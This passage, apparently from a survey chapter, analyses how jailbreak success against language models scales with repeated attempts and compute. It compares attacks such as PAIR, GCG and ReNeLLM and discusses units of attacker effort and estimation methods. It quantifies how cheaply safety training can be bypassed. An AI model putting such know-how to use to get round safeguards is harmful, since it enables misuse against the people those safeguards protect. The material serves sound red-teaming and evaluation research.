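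### How a spread in difficulty slows growth

The power law seems to conflict with the formula $1-(1-p)^K$, under which the chance of failure on any one request shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found that the chance of failure did shrink exponentially on each individual request, and followed a power law only when averaged across requests.

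The reason is that the requests still unbroken after many attempts are the hardest ones. After $K$ attempts, nearly all requests with $p$ well above $1/K$ have fallen, and nearly all of those with $p$ well below $1/K$ have survived. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many requests have a $p$ close to zero. If their density near zero is $C p^{\,b-1}$, then for large $K$

$$1 - \text{ASR@}K \approx \int_0^\infty C p^{\,b-1} e^{-Kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,K^{-b}$$

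where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and $e^{-Kp}$ approximates $(1-p)^K$ for small $p$.

In the simplest case, the values of $p$ in a list of requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after $K$ attempts is then exactly $1/(K+1)$, which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had $p = 0.5$ instead, the success rate on one attempt would be the same, but only 0.2% of requests would remain unbroken after 9 attempts.

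Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the density of requests with single-attempt success rates near zero does too. This accounts for the one clear exception in the Best-of-N results, Llama 3 8B, where success grew faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the budget, so the data had no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average's growth.

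### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Making 10,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. Their predictions for text attacks were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were too low for the models that had high success rates after 10,000 attempts.

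Another approach is to estimate $p$ for each request and put the estimates into the formula. This can fail badly for the requests that matter most, those that are hardest to jailbreak. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, the estimate is $p = 0$, and the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. But when $p = 1\%$, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail, while at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

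Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the whole spread of $p$ at once. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most probable, including the zeros. Near $p = 0$ a Beta distribution behaves like $p^{\,\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ plays the part of $b$ in the power law, and a larger $\alpha$ means faster growth. From $n$ attempts per request they predict

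$$\text{ASR@}K \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests have fallen after 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.3$, this predicts 80% after 1,000.

In tests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, the Beta method used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the request-by-request method. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the true rate was 97.6%. The Beta method predicted 96.4%, and the request-by-request method predicted 81.1%. The worst Beta prediction was about 6 points too low.

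Predicting how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate is harder than predicting the success rate, because the curve is nearly flat at high rates. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B on 95% of requests. For random text changes, they predicted 466, and the true number was 484. For Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to write jailbreaks, they predicted about 380, and the true number was 320.

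These errors are for predictions that extrapolate to at most five or ten times the number of attempts used for the fit. The predictions depend on how $p$ is distributed below $1/n$, a range in which $n$ attempts can barely distinguish one request from another. A Beta distribution also has no requests with $p$ exactly 0, so the method assumes that every request will eventually succeed. This would be wrong for the half of Model B's requests that can't be jailbroken. The fitted parameters describe one combination of attack, model, judge and kind of request, and changing any of these requires a new fit.

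### From polynomial to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the form of the scaling law. They sampled responses from Llama models and from OLMo, another open-weight family, to harmful requests from AdvBench and other lists. Some prompts contained only the request, while others added adversarial text found by GCG or AutoDAN. Here $K$ counts only the sampled responses, not the search for the adversarial text.

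Their argument depends on the smallest $p$ in the population of requests, $p_{\min}$. They write it as $1 - e^{-\mu}$, so the safest request gets a safe response with probability $e^{-\mu}$. They assume that the share of requests whose safe probability is at least $e^{-\mu}(1-\varepsilon)$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\nu}$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. A request with safe probability $e^{-\mu}(1-\varepsilon)$ survives $K$ attempts with probability $e^{-\mu K}(1-\varepsilon)^K$. The factor $e^{-\mu K}$ is the same for every request, and averaging the other factor gives a power law for the reason already described. For large $K$, the result is

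$$1 - \text{ASR@}K \approx c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,K^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu K}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu = 0$ and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has $p = 1\%$, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 10 attempts, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1,000. The curve then looks like a power law at first and drops away steeply after about 100 attempts.

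Halder and colleagues built a simplified model from the physics of spin glasses (disordered magnets) to show how adversarial text might raise $\mu$. An answer is a string of +1s and −1s, and the prompt determines an energy for each string. Low-energy strings are more probable and form clusters, some of which count as unsafe. Adversarial text adds a bias towards the unsafe clusters. Some prompts remain almost perfectly safe if the bias is weak, and growth stays polynomial. If it is strong, every prompt has a definite chance of an unsafe answer, and growth becomes exponential. Real language models are far more complicated, but the formula depends only on the assumption about the safest requests.

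The experiments are consistent with this account. On Llama-3.2-3B, GCG text changed the distribution of safe probabilities near its upper end, and the success rate grew faster than a power law. On a stronger closed model, listed in the paper as GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed close to a power law even under attack. The paper concludes that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

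*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) attributes the exponential part of the curve to the short lists of requests. Once every request but the hardest has been broken, the expected unbroken share of a list of $n$ requests after $K$ attempts is $(1-p_{\min})^K/n$, where $p_{\min}$ is the chance of breaking the hardest request in one attempt. This is exponential in $K$ however difficulty is distributed in the wider population of requests. To test this explanation, Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests on small Qwen2.5 models, then recalculated the curves for random subsets of the list. Curves for larger subsets took more attempts to become exponential, which suggests that the exponential part is not a property of the model alone.

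Biroli also disputes the power law. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, without levelling off. In his model, the chance of success falls exponentially with the total height of two barriers, one fixed for each request and one that varies with each random variant of the prompt. The logarithm of a request's average $p$ then roughly follows a bell curve. Fewer requests have an average $p$ extremely close to zero than under a power law, so the exponent keeps rising.

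He fitted the model to at most 100 variants per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution were off by factors of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other. Simple power laws were off by factors between 1.4 and 20, depending on the language model and the judge.

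Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights, although a check with character-level changes gave a similar structure. Biroli's main judge was also very unreliable: in a blind check on the smaller Qwen model, a human agreed with only 14% of the judge's harmful labels, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. The model of the curve predicted about equally well with the stricter labels, so the finding about the curve's shape is better supported than any of the success rates.

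Biroli's result weakens the case for a true exponential law but does not settle the question. Adversarial text makes the hardest requests easier, so under either explanation the exponential part should start after fewer attempts. The two explanations also predict much the same curve for a fixed list of requests, but they differ on whether the steep drop would appear among requests outside the list. Varying the length of the list with GCG or AutoDAN text in the prompt would help distinguish them. Biroli varied it only for random noise, and his model does not cover those two attacks.

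### Eleven attacks under equal budgets

Success rates rise faster with extra attempts for some attacks than for others, so the choice of $K$ can decide which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 published attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model. Every response from the target counts as one call, including refusals and those an attack collects while warming up. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o.

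The table gives average success rates over the five targets on JailbreakBench for the eight attacks that can keep producing new prompts.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
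| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

ReNeLLM, which uses an attacker model to rewrite the request and embed it in another task, has the highest success rate at every budget. The order of the other attacks changes considerably with the number of calls. PAIR is last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP is well ahead of Best-of-N at first, but the two are equal at 30 calls, and Best-of-N is 7 points ahead at the largest budget, even though it uses no attacker model. The three remaining attacks use fixed templates or encodings and run out of prompts after a few calls. One of them, CodeAttack, reached 91.2% with its eight templates, though the number of calls doesn't include the work of writing them.

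Some of these positions depend on the attacker model. When He and colleagues replaced the Qwen attacker with a Mistral model of similar size, Rainbow Teaming fell from 77.2% to 66.4% at 100 calls and from third place to fifth. The judge may also overstate the success of ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which both hide requests inside code. Zhang and colleagues warn that safety classifiers like the one used here can react to harmful wording repeated in a coded exchange even when the answer contains nothing harmful. But in a smaller comparison with GPT-4o as a strict judge and a limit of 20 calls, ReNeLLM and CodeAttack still beat TAP and Best-of-N by wide margins on both gpt-oss models, so their lead on those models is probably real.

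He et al. give three reasons for counting calls to the target instead of FLOPs. Every black-box attack has to call the target, but only some use an attacker model. Companies limit calls to their services and may suspend accounts that send repeated harmful requests, so attackers can make only so many. Outsiders can count their calls to a closed model but can't know how much computation it uses. The last two reasons matter little for an open-weight model on an attacker's own hardware, where nobody limits the calls and the model's size is public.

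Ehghaghi and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a fixed number of queries, because the computation attacks need can differ by orders of magnitude. The attacker calls recorded by He and colleagues support the objection. To break 60% of JailbreakBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target call per request, and PAIR needed a limit of 13. But ReNeLLM made an average of 17.5 attacker calls per request, because it may rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it, while PAIR made only 7.1. PAIR makes about as many target calls as attacker calls, so the two models probably generated about 14 responses per request in total, compared with more than 18 for ReNeLLM. The attacker and target were of similar size, so PAIR probably used less computation, even though its limit on target calls was 13 times as high.

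## Counting effort in queries, computation, money and time

Attempts differ widely in the work behind them, so comparing attacks requires a unit of effort, and every unit in use leaves something out.

### Queries and tokens

The simplest unit is the query, or call, which is one prompt sent to a model and the response to it. Papers differ in which calls they count. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) counts calls to the target, to the attacker model and to a small model that repairs badly formatted output, but not calls to its judges. By this count, it reports 7.9 queries per success for its own attack and 35.3 for PAIR. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) counts calls to the target, but for GCG it counts optimisation steps and treats them as comparable. Each step runs the model hundreds of times, so this figure greatly understates the effort GCG takes.

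Running queries in parallel also affects the count. In one record from JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues list 30 queries for a PAIR attack that succeeded on the fifth query. PAIR runs 30 streams at once, so it had presumably sent all 30 prompts before checking any replies. An attacker who sent them one at a time would have stopped after five, but might have waited longer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also recording failed calls and retries, and separately listing the calls used to construct an attack.

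Queries also vary in length. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) measured an average of 15 tokens for a plain harmful question and 677 for a jailbreak prompt written by a person. Companies usually charge by the token, so the number of tokens reflects cost better than the number of queries does. But processing a token takes far more computation in a large model than in a small one, so some researchers count computation instead.

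### Computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a TFLOP is a trillion of them. To process or generate one token, a language model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ parameters that handles $L$ tokens therefore needs about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to process or generate each token. An 8-billion-parameter model writing 256 tokens therefore uses about $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 256 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. The rule ignores the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes important only in long texts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so $N$ should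 count only those.

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up these costs for every model that an attack involves. One step of their template attack costs

$$2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J$$

where $N_T$ and $N_J$ are the sizes of the target and the judge, $L_T$ is the length of the response and $L_J$ is the length of the text the judge reads. PAIR adds $2N_A L_A$ for the attacker model. GCG adds $131 \times 2N_T L_S$, where $L_S$ is the length of the request plus the suffix. Of the 131 passes, 128 are for the candidates and 3 are an allowance for the gradient.

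The judge can use more computation than any other part of an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues give average lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for responses and 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input. If the judge were as large as the target, checking a response would take about eight times as much computation as generating it. However, these lengths don't fit the paper's totals. They imply at least 28 TFLOPs for each judgement, but the paper reports that the template attack succeeded on half the requests to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with an average of 8.2 TFLOPs per request. The paper's ratios between amounts of computation are probably more reliable than the amounts themselves.

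### Spending computation on responses instead of optimisation

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured computation in FLOPs to study whether attacks use it well in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Most optimisation attacks improve a prompt over many steps, then generate a single response. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests, and saved the prompt from every step. They then sampled many responses to each saved prompt and scored them with a StrongREJECT judge. This let them calculate what an attack would have achieved with fewer steps and more responses.

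The table lists how much computation the attacks use against Llama 3.1 8B, in TFLOPs. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens sampled from a language model, and REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that uses feedback from a judge.

| Attack | One optimisation step | Processing the finished prompt | One 256-token response | Responses for the cost of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 26 |
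| BEAST | 220 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 58 |
| GCG | 330 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 87 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 1,400 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 368 |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 12 | 3.8 | 421 |

The response takes 3.8 TFLOPs rather than 4.1 because Beyer and colleagues count only the 7.5 billion parameters outside the model's token embeddings. A GCG step takes as much computation as processing 22,000 tokens, or about 43 tokens for each of its 512 candidates. The ratios in the last column come from dividing the published compute figures. The paper's main text gives somewhat different ratios, including 92 for GCG and 322 for AutoDAN.

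A full GCG run in this study had 250 steps, and generating 50 responses at the end instead of one added only about half a step's worth of computation. The extra responses raised the success rate from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 73% on Gemma 3 1B. Gemma therefore looked harder to break than Llama with one response per request, but easier with 50. Across all experiments, moving computation from steps to responses raised success by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs, or achieved the same success with up to 100 times less computation.

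Other tests in the paper show that some of the optimisation contributed little. The next table combines their success rates on Llama 3.1 8B with the costs above.

| GCG steps | Responses | Success rate | TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain request) | 50 | 46% | 190 |
| 5 | 50 | 46% | 1,840 |
| 250 | 1 | 37% | 82,500 |
| 250 | 50 | 79% | 82,700 |

Repeating the plain request 50 times did at least as well as 250 optimisation steps followed by one response, and used less than a four-hundredth of the computation. With only 100 requests, the nine-point difference in success could be chance. The result for plain requests comes from a separate test that varied the temperature, so its exact match with the five-step result means little. Optimisation still helped a lot when combined with sampling, since 250 steps and 50 responses reached 79%. It mainly reduced refusals. On most models,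 the harmful share of the other responses hardly changed. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they went on.

The judge's errors make these success rates less certain. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with 59% of the flags on single responses, and with 54% in cases where the judge had flagged just one response out of many. The paper's correction for false positives lowers GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 only from 65% to 62%. But the correction apparently treats the judge's mistakes as independent, and the corrected single-response rates imply that 79% of flags were right, rather than the 59% that the two people agreed with. The true success rate could therefore be considerably lower than 62%.

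The FLOP counts also leave out judging, and an attacker who samples heavily needs more of it. If an 8-billion-parameter judge had to read 1,000 tokens for each response, generating and judging a response would take about 20 TFLOPs. One GCG step would then use as much computation as 17 responses instead of 87. Sampling would still take much less computation than optimisation.

### Time, money and skill

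Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and can be multiplied by a constant to estimate energy, time or money. They expect rankings by FLOPs to stay the same after this conversion. That requires the same multiplier for every kind of work, which isn't always realistic. When a model writes a response, the hardware has to read the weights from memory for each new token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating many responses in one batch lets each read serve the whole batch. Beyer and colleagues caution that their savings in FLOPs become comparable savings in time only with batching and similar techniques.

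Ehghaghi and colleagues report that attacking 200 requests on one Nvidia L40S graphics processor, with up to ten steps each, took 0.5 to 1 hour with templates or PAIR and 3 to 10 hours with GCG. That is 9 to 18 seconds per request for templates or PAIR and 1 to 3 minutes for GCG. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, each request would cost at most half a cent with templates or PAIR and 1.5 to 5 cents with GCG.

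Prices charged by AI companies follow a different pattern again. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, used list prices to estimate the cost of TrojFill, a template attack that rewrites part of the prompt after each failure. Their example target was GPT-4o, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, although the 2NL rule charges both kinds equally. Preparing a request cost $0.00014. Each round then cost $0.00010 for the attacker model and $0.00358 for the target. Five rounds come to

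$$0.00014 + 5 \times (0.00010 + 0.00358) \approx \$0.0185$$

or, as the paper puts it, less than 2 cents per jailbreak.

The sum omits the judge calls needed after each round to decide whether to stop, the manual checking of answers, and the work of designing the template, which an attacker could spread over many uses. It also omits the requests on which the attack failed. These hardly matter for GPT-4o, where the success rate was 97%, but on the open-weight Llama 3 8B it was 77%, so counting failures would add about 30% to the cost per success. On the other hand, the estimate includes all five rounds, although on most models the attack succeeded on over 70% of requests in the first. The price of the target's answer looks low, since $0.00358 buys at most 358 output tokens and the paper describes the answers as long and detailed. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still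 be small. In 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* had already reported that a PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna cost under 3 cents and took 34 seconds. For reusable attacks, Timm and colleagues divide everything they spent by the number of attacks they found.

Human effort is harder to measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures it as working time and models an attacker's chance of success as a function of time spent, with one curve for a model with safeguards and another for a model without them. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers keep the progress they have made and continue on the curve without safeguards. Working time includes work that FLOPs don't measure, such as reading failed replies and thinking of a new approach, but it depends on who does the work. An expert may need an hour for a task that takes a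 novice a week, and skill has no agreed unit. Automated attacks such as PAIR build some of that skill into software, so a low query count may depend on earlier expert work.

### Averages that leave out failures

Whatever the unit, the commonest error is to average effort over successes only. Suppose a researcher runs an attack on 100 requests to each of two models, with a limit of 20 queries per request. Model A breaks on 90 requests after an average of 4 queries, and Model B on 30 after an average of 3. The averages make B look easier to break, because they leave out the 70 requests on which the attack used up all 20 queries and got nothing. Counting the failures gives

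$$\text{effort per success} = \frac{\text{effort on successes} + \text{effort on failures}}{\text{number of successes}}$$

For A this is $(90 \times 4 + 10 \times 20)/90 = 6.2$ queries, and for B it is $(30 \times 3 + 70 \times 20)/30 = 49.7$. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation to compare numerical optimisation programs.

The original PAIR paper averaged query counts over successful attacks only. It limited each attack to 90 queries, so if every failed attack used all 90, the number of queries per success, including those spent on failures, can be calculated from the published results.

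| Target model | Success rate | Queries, successes only | Queries per success, failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |

Claude-1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4 by the published averages, but it took about 24 times as many queries per success as GPT-4 when failures are counted. The leaderboard that Chao and colleagues built for JailbreakBench lists 2,205 queries for PAIR on Llama-2. That is so close to 2,216, the figure with failures counted, that it probably includes failures too. For GCG on the same model, the leaderboard lists 12.8 million queries, which is exactly how many 100 runs of 256,000 candidates would use per success if two runs succeeded.

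Query averages in recent work are still easy to misread. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that, on the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, the multi-turn attack Crescendo averaged 6.94 queries and another attack, CC-BOS, averaged 12.74. But Crescendo succeeded on only 2% of the JailbreakBench requests, while CC-BOS succeeded on all of them. If the averages cover every request, Crescendo needed 347 queries per success. *PsychJail* (2026) reports averages of 1.20 to 1.37 turns on four models, but counts only successful conversations.

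*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) avoids the error by dividing the success rate by the average number of queries, with failures included. The result is the inverse of effort per success. The paper's attack, JailExpert, scored 28.0 on Llama-2-7B, which is 0.28 successes per query, or 3.6 queries per success. PAIR scored 0.2, or roughly 500 queries per success. But JailExpert started with 190 successful attacks on that model from earlier runs of other methods, and its score does not appear to include the queries that produced them.

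Effort per success depends on when the attacker gives up. If all of Model B's successes came within five queries, lowering the limit from 20 to five would cut its effort per success from 49.7 to 14.7. Hansen and colleagues warn that when fewer than half of the runs succeed, a limit set only for the benchmark can make performance look worse than it is. The formula also ignores that some requests are much harder than others, so its average applies to someone who doesn't mind which requests on the list succeed. For someone who wants the answer to one of Model B's 70 unbroken requests, the results show only that 20 queries were not enough. If no attack succeeds, effort per success is undefined.

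### Attacks that stop before succeeding

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ended before the event of interest happened. A failed attack is censored because the researcher knows only that success would have taken more effort than the attack used. Success might have taken 21 queries or 21,000.

The median can often include failed attacks without a guess about how much effort they would have needed. It is the effort within which attacks succeed on half of all requests, with failures ranked after every success. Model A's median is at most 7 queries, because a higher median would push the average for its successes above 4. Model B's median is above 20 queries, but the experiment can't determine it more precisely.

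Attacks may also stop at different points, for example because a program crashes or the money runs out. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, estimates the share of requests still unbroken after $k$ queries as

$$S(k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of attacks still running just before query $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that succeed on it. Imagine ten attacks. Two succeed on the first query, leaving an unbroken share of 0.8, and then a crash stops four of the others. One of the remaining four succeeds on the second query, so the share falls to $0.8 \times 3/4 = 0.6$. One of the last three succeeds on the third, and it falls to $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$. The estimated median is therefore three queries. Leaving the crashed attacks out altogether would have given two. The method assumes that the interrupted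 attacks had the same prospects as those that continued, so it gives misleading results if researchers abandon the attacks that look hopeless.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply this kind of analysis to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Their attack tries up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns for each plan, and they record which plan succeeded first. For each number of plans $s$ they calculate $D(s)$, the share of tasks broken by then, and add up the shares:

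$$\text{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{s_{\max}} D(s)$$

The total is called restricted mean jailbreak discovery. With a limit of 20 attempts, it would be 20 if every attack succeeded immediately and 0 if all of them failed, so a higher value means the model is easier to break. Model A would get 15.3 and Model B 5.4. One weakness is that the measure counts a one-turn plan the same as a ten-turn plan.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the average number of steps before an agent ends an episode, with unfinished runs counted up to a limit of 20. The corresponding averages for the two models here are 5.6 and 14.9 queries per request.

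### A success rate with a discount for effort

In October 2026, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed combining success and effort in a single score. For each request they calculate

$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of steps after the first, and $N$ is the most the attack may take. The constant $c$ sets the size of the discount, and they use 0.2. The average of $Z$ over all requests is the cost-aware success rate.

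With $c = 0.2$, every success scores between 0.8 and 1. An attack that succeeds on all requests, but only at the last permitted step, scores 80% and ranks above one that succeeds on 79% of requests with its first query, which scores 79%, however large $N$ is. Raising $c$ would change the order, but the formula doesn't determine the right value.

Menon and Cheng tested GCG with 250 steps and PAIR with 20 on three older open-weight models. On Zephyr-7B, the discount reduced GCG's success rate from 53% to 45.07% and PAIR's from 60% to 48%. PAIR's score was exactly 0.8 times its plain success rate on all three models. Every success received the maximum penalty because, as Menon and Cheng explain, PAIR always ran for all 20 iterations. Its discount therefore reflects the decision not to stop early, regardless of how many queries PAIR needed.

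The discount also depends on each attack's own limit, so it isn't suitable for comparing attacks with different limits. About 220 of GCG's 250 steps receive a smaller penalty than 20 steps of PAIR. The score doesn't include the extra work inside each GCG step.

Menon and Cheng penalise extra queries because each one gives the operator of a deployed system another chance to notice the attack. That reason doesn't apply to an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware. They recommend reporting the plain success rate next to the discounted one. Reporting the plain rate next to effort per success, with the unit and the limit stated, would be more informative and wouldn't require choosing $c$.

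## Success as a function of computation

Effort per success depends on when the attacker gives up, so a single figure applies to only one stopping point. Plotting success against computation shows how the result changes with the stopping point. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi et al.) calls this plot a risk-compute curve, where risk is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far.

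### Drawing the curve

All three of their attacks use the same loop. At each step, the target model answers the current prompt, and a judge evaluates the prompt and the answer. If the judge labels the answer unsafe, the attack stops. Otherwise, the attack produces another prompt, up to a limit of $\lambda$ steps.

The computation per step depends heavily on the attack. If the target has 8 billion parameters and the request plus suffix is 40 tokens long, the 131 passes in a GCG step take about 84 TFLOPs, while writing a 250-token response takes 4 TFLOPs.

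Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point on the curve. The point's height, $R(\lambda)$, is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and its horizontal position, $C(\lambda)$, is the average computation used per request up to that step. Suppose somebody runs a template attack on ten requests, with a limit of five steps and 5 TFLOPs of computation per step. The attack on each request stops once it succeeds, so the average grows more slowly as more attacks succeed.

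| Step | Attacks still running | Successes at this step | Average TFLOPs per request so far | Requests broken so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 40% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 15.5 | 70% |

A straight line between the second and third points reaches 50% success at 10.5 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues call this the compute to 50% risk, and they list it as infinite if the attack never succeeds on half the requests.

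The horizontal axis shows the average compute used per request, which is lower than the amount an attacker must be prepared to use on any one request. In the example, breaking 60% of the requests took an average of 12 TFLOPs per request, but the attacker had to be prepared to run three steps, or 15 TFLOPs, on any request not broken sooner.

### Average efficiency

The second summary number, average efficiency, measures how much risk an attack produces per unit of computation. As Ehghaghi and colleagues write the formula, the result has no units, but their tables give it in risk per TFLOP. The published values are consistent with that unit. On JailbreakBench, 24 combinations of model and attack reached 50% risk, and the average efficiency of each is within about 20% of the value obtained by dividing 0.5 by the compute needed to reach 50% risk.

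There is a simple reason why the two numbers track each other so closely. Suppose that every step costs $c$ and succeeds with the same probability $p$ on every request. An attack is still running after $j$ failed steps with probability $(1-p)^j$, so the average spending is

$$C(\lambda) = c\sum_{j=0}^{\lambda-1}(1-p)^j = \frac{c}{p}\left[1-(1-p)^\lambda\right] = \frac{c}{p}\,R(\lambda)$$

The curve is then a straight line with slope $p/c$. The compute to 50% risk is $c/(2p)$ and the efficiency is $p/c$, so either number determines the other. If requests differ in difficulty, the attack succeeds on the easy ones first and the curve flattens.

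Average efficiency, expressed as risk per TFLOP, is roughly the inverse of effort per success, including the effort spent on failures. In the invented example, 70% risk for 15.5 TFLOPs is 0.045 per TFLOP, or 22 TFLOPs per success. Average efficiency is most useful when an attack doesn't reach 50% risk, because the compute to 50% risk then can't distinguish an attack that came close from one that came nowhere near.

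### The experiments and their judge

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models: four training stages of Tulu 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three Qwen3 models. They used one of the Qwen3 models only as a target for attacks developed on a smaller model. They tested the 200 standard HarmBench requests and the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, allowed at most ten steps per request, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

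The models ranked in almost the same order on both test sets, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00, where 1.00 means identical order. But the two sets share some requests and were run with the same attacks and judge, so comparing them would not reveal bias in any of these.

Such a bias is likely, because the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is given the latest prompt but not the original request. In the researchers' example of a PAIR success, the original request is for a way to download pirated files without getting caught. After nine rewrites, the prompt has become a question about how to set up a file-sharing program to download and share open-source software. The model gives ordinary, legal advice, and the judge labels this unsafe. One example can't show how often this happened, but PAIR's success rates on these models may be too high.

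In the template example, the prompt that succeeded at step 10 is the same one that failed at step 2, so the attack succeeded by repeating a prompt. One of the eight templates is also just the request with nothing added. The template results therefore combine the direct-request rate, the effect of repeated sampling and the effect of the templates themselves.

### How training changed the cost

Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its developers released a version from each stage of training. The base version has had only pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

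The table gives the compute to 50% risk on JailbreakBench in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Stage | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 60.0 (100%) |
| SFT | 51.8 (51%) | not reached (40%) | not reached (34%) |
| DPO | 37.1 (73%) | 88.6 (74%) | 482.9 (58%) |
| RLVR | 27.3 (88%) | 83.4 (78%) | 494.1 (58%) |

The SFT version was the hardest to break with every attack, and later training undid part of the gain. All four versions have the same number of parameters, so each attack step takes about the same amount of computation, and the differences in total computation come mainly from the number of steps. The researchers suggest that DPO overfitted to preference data containing few adversarial prompts, and that RLVR's rewards for correct answers gave the model less incentive to refuse. Both explanations are plausible, but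 the experiment doesn't test them.

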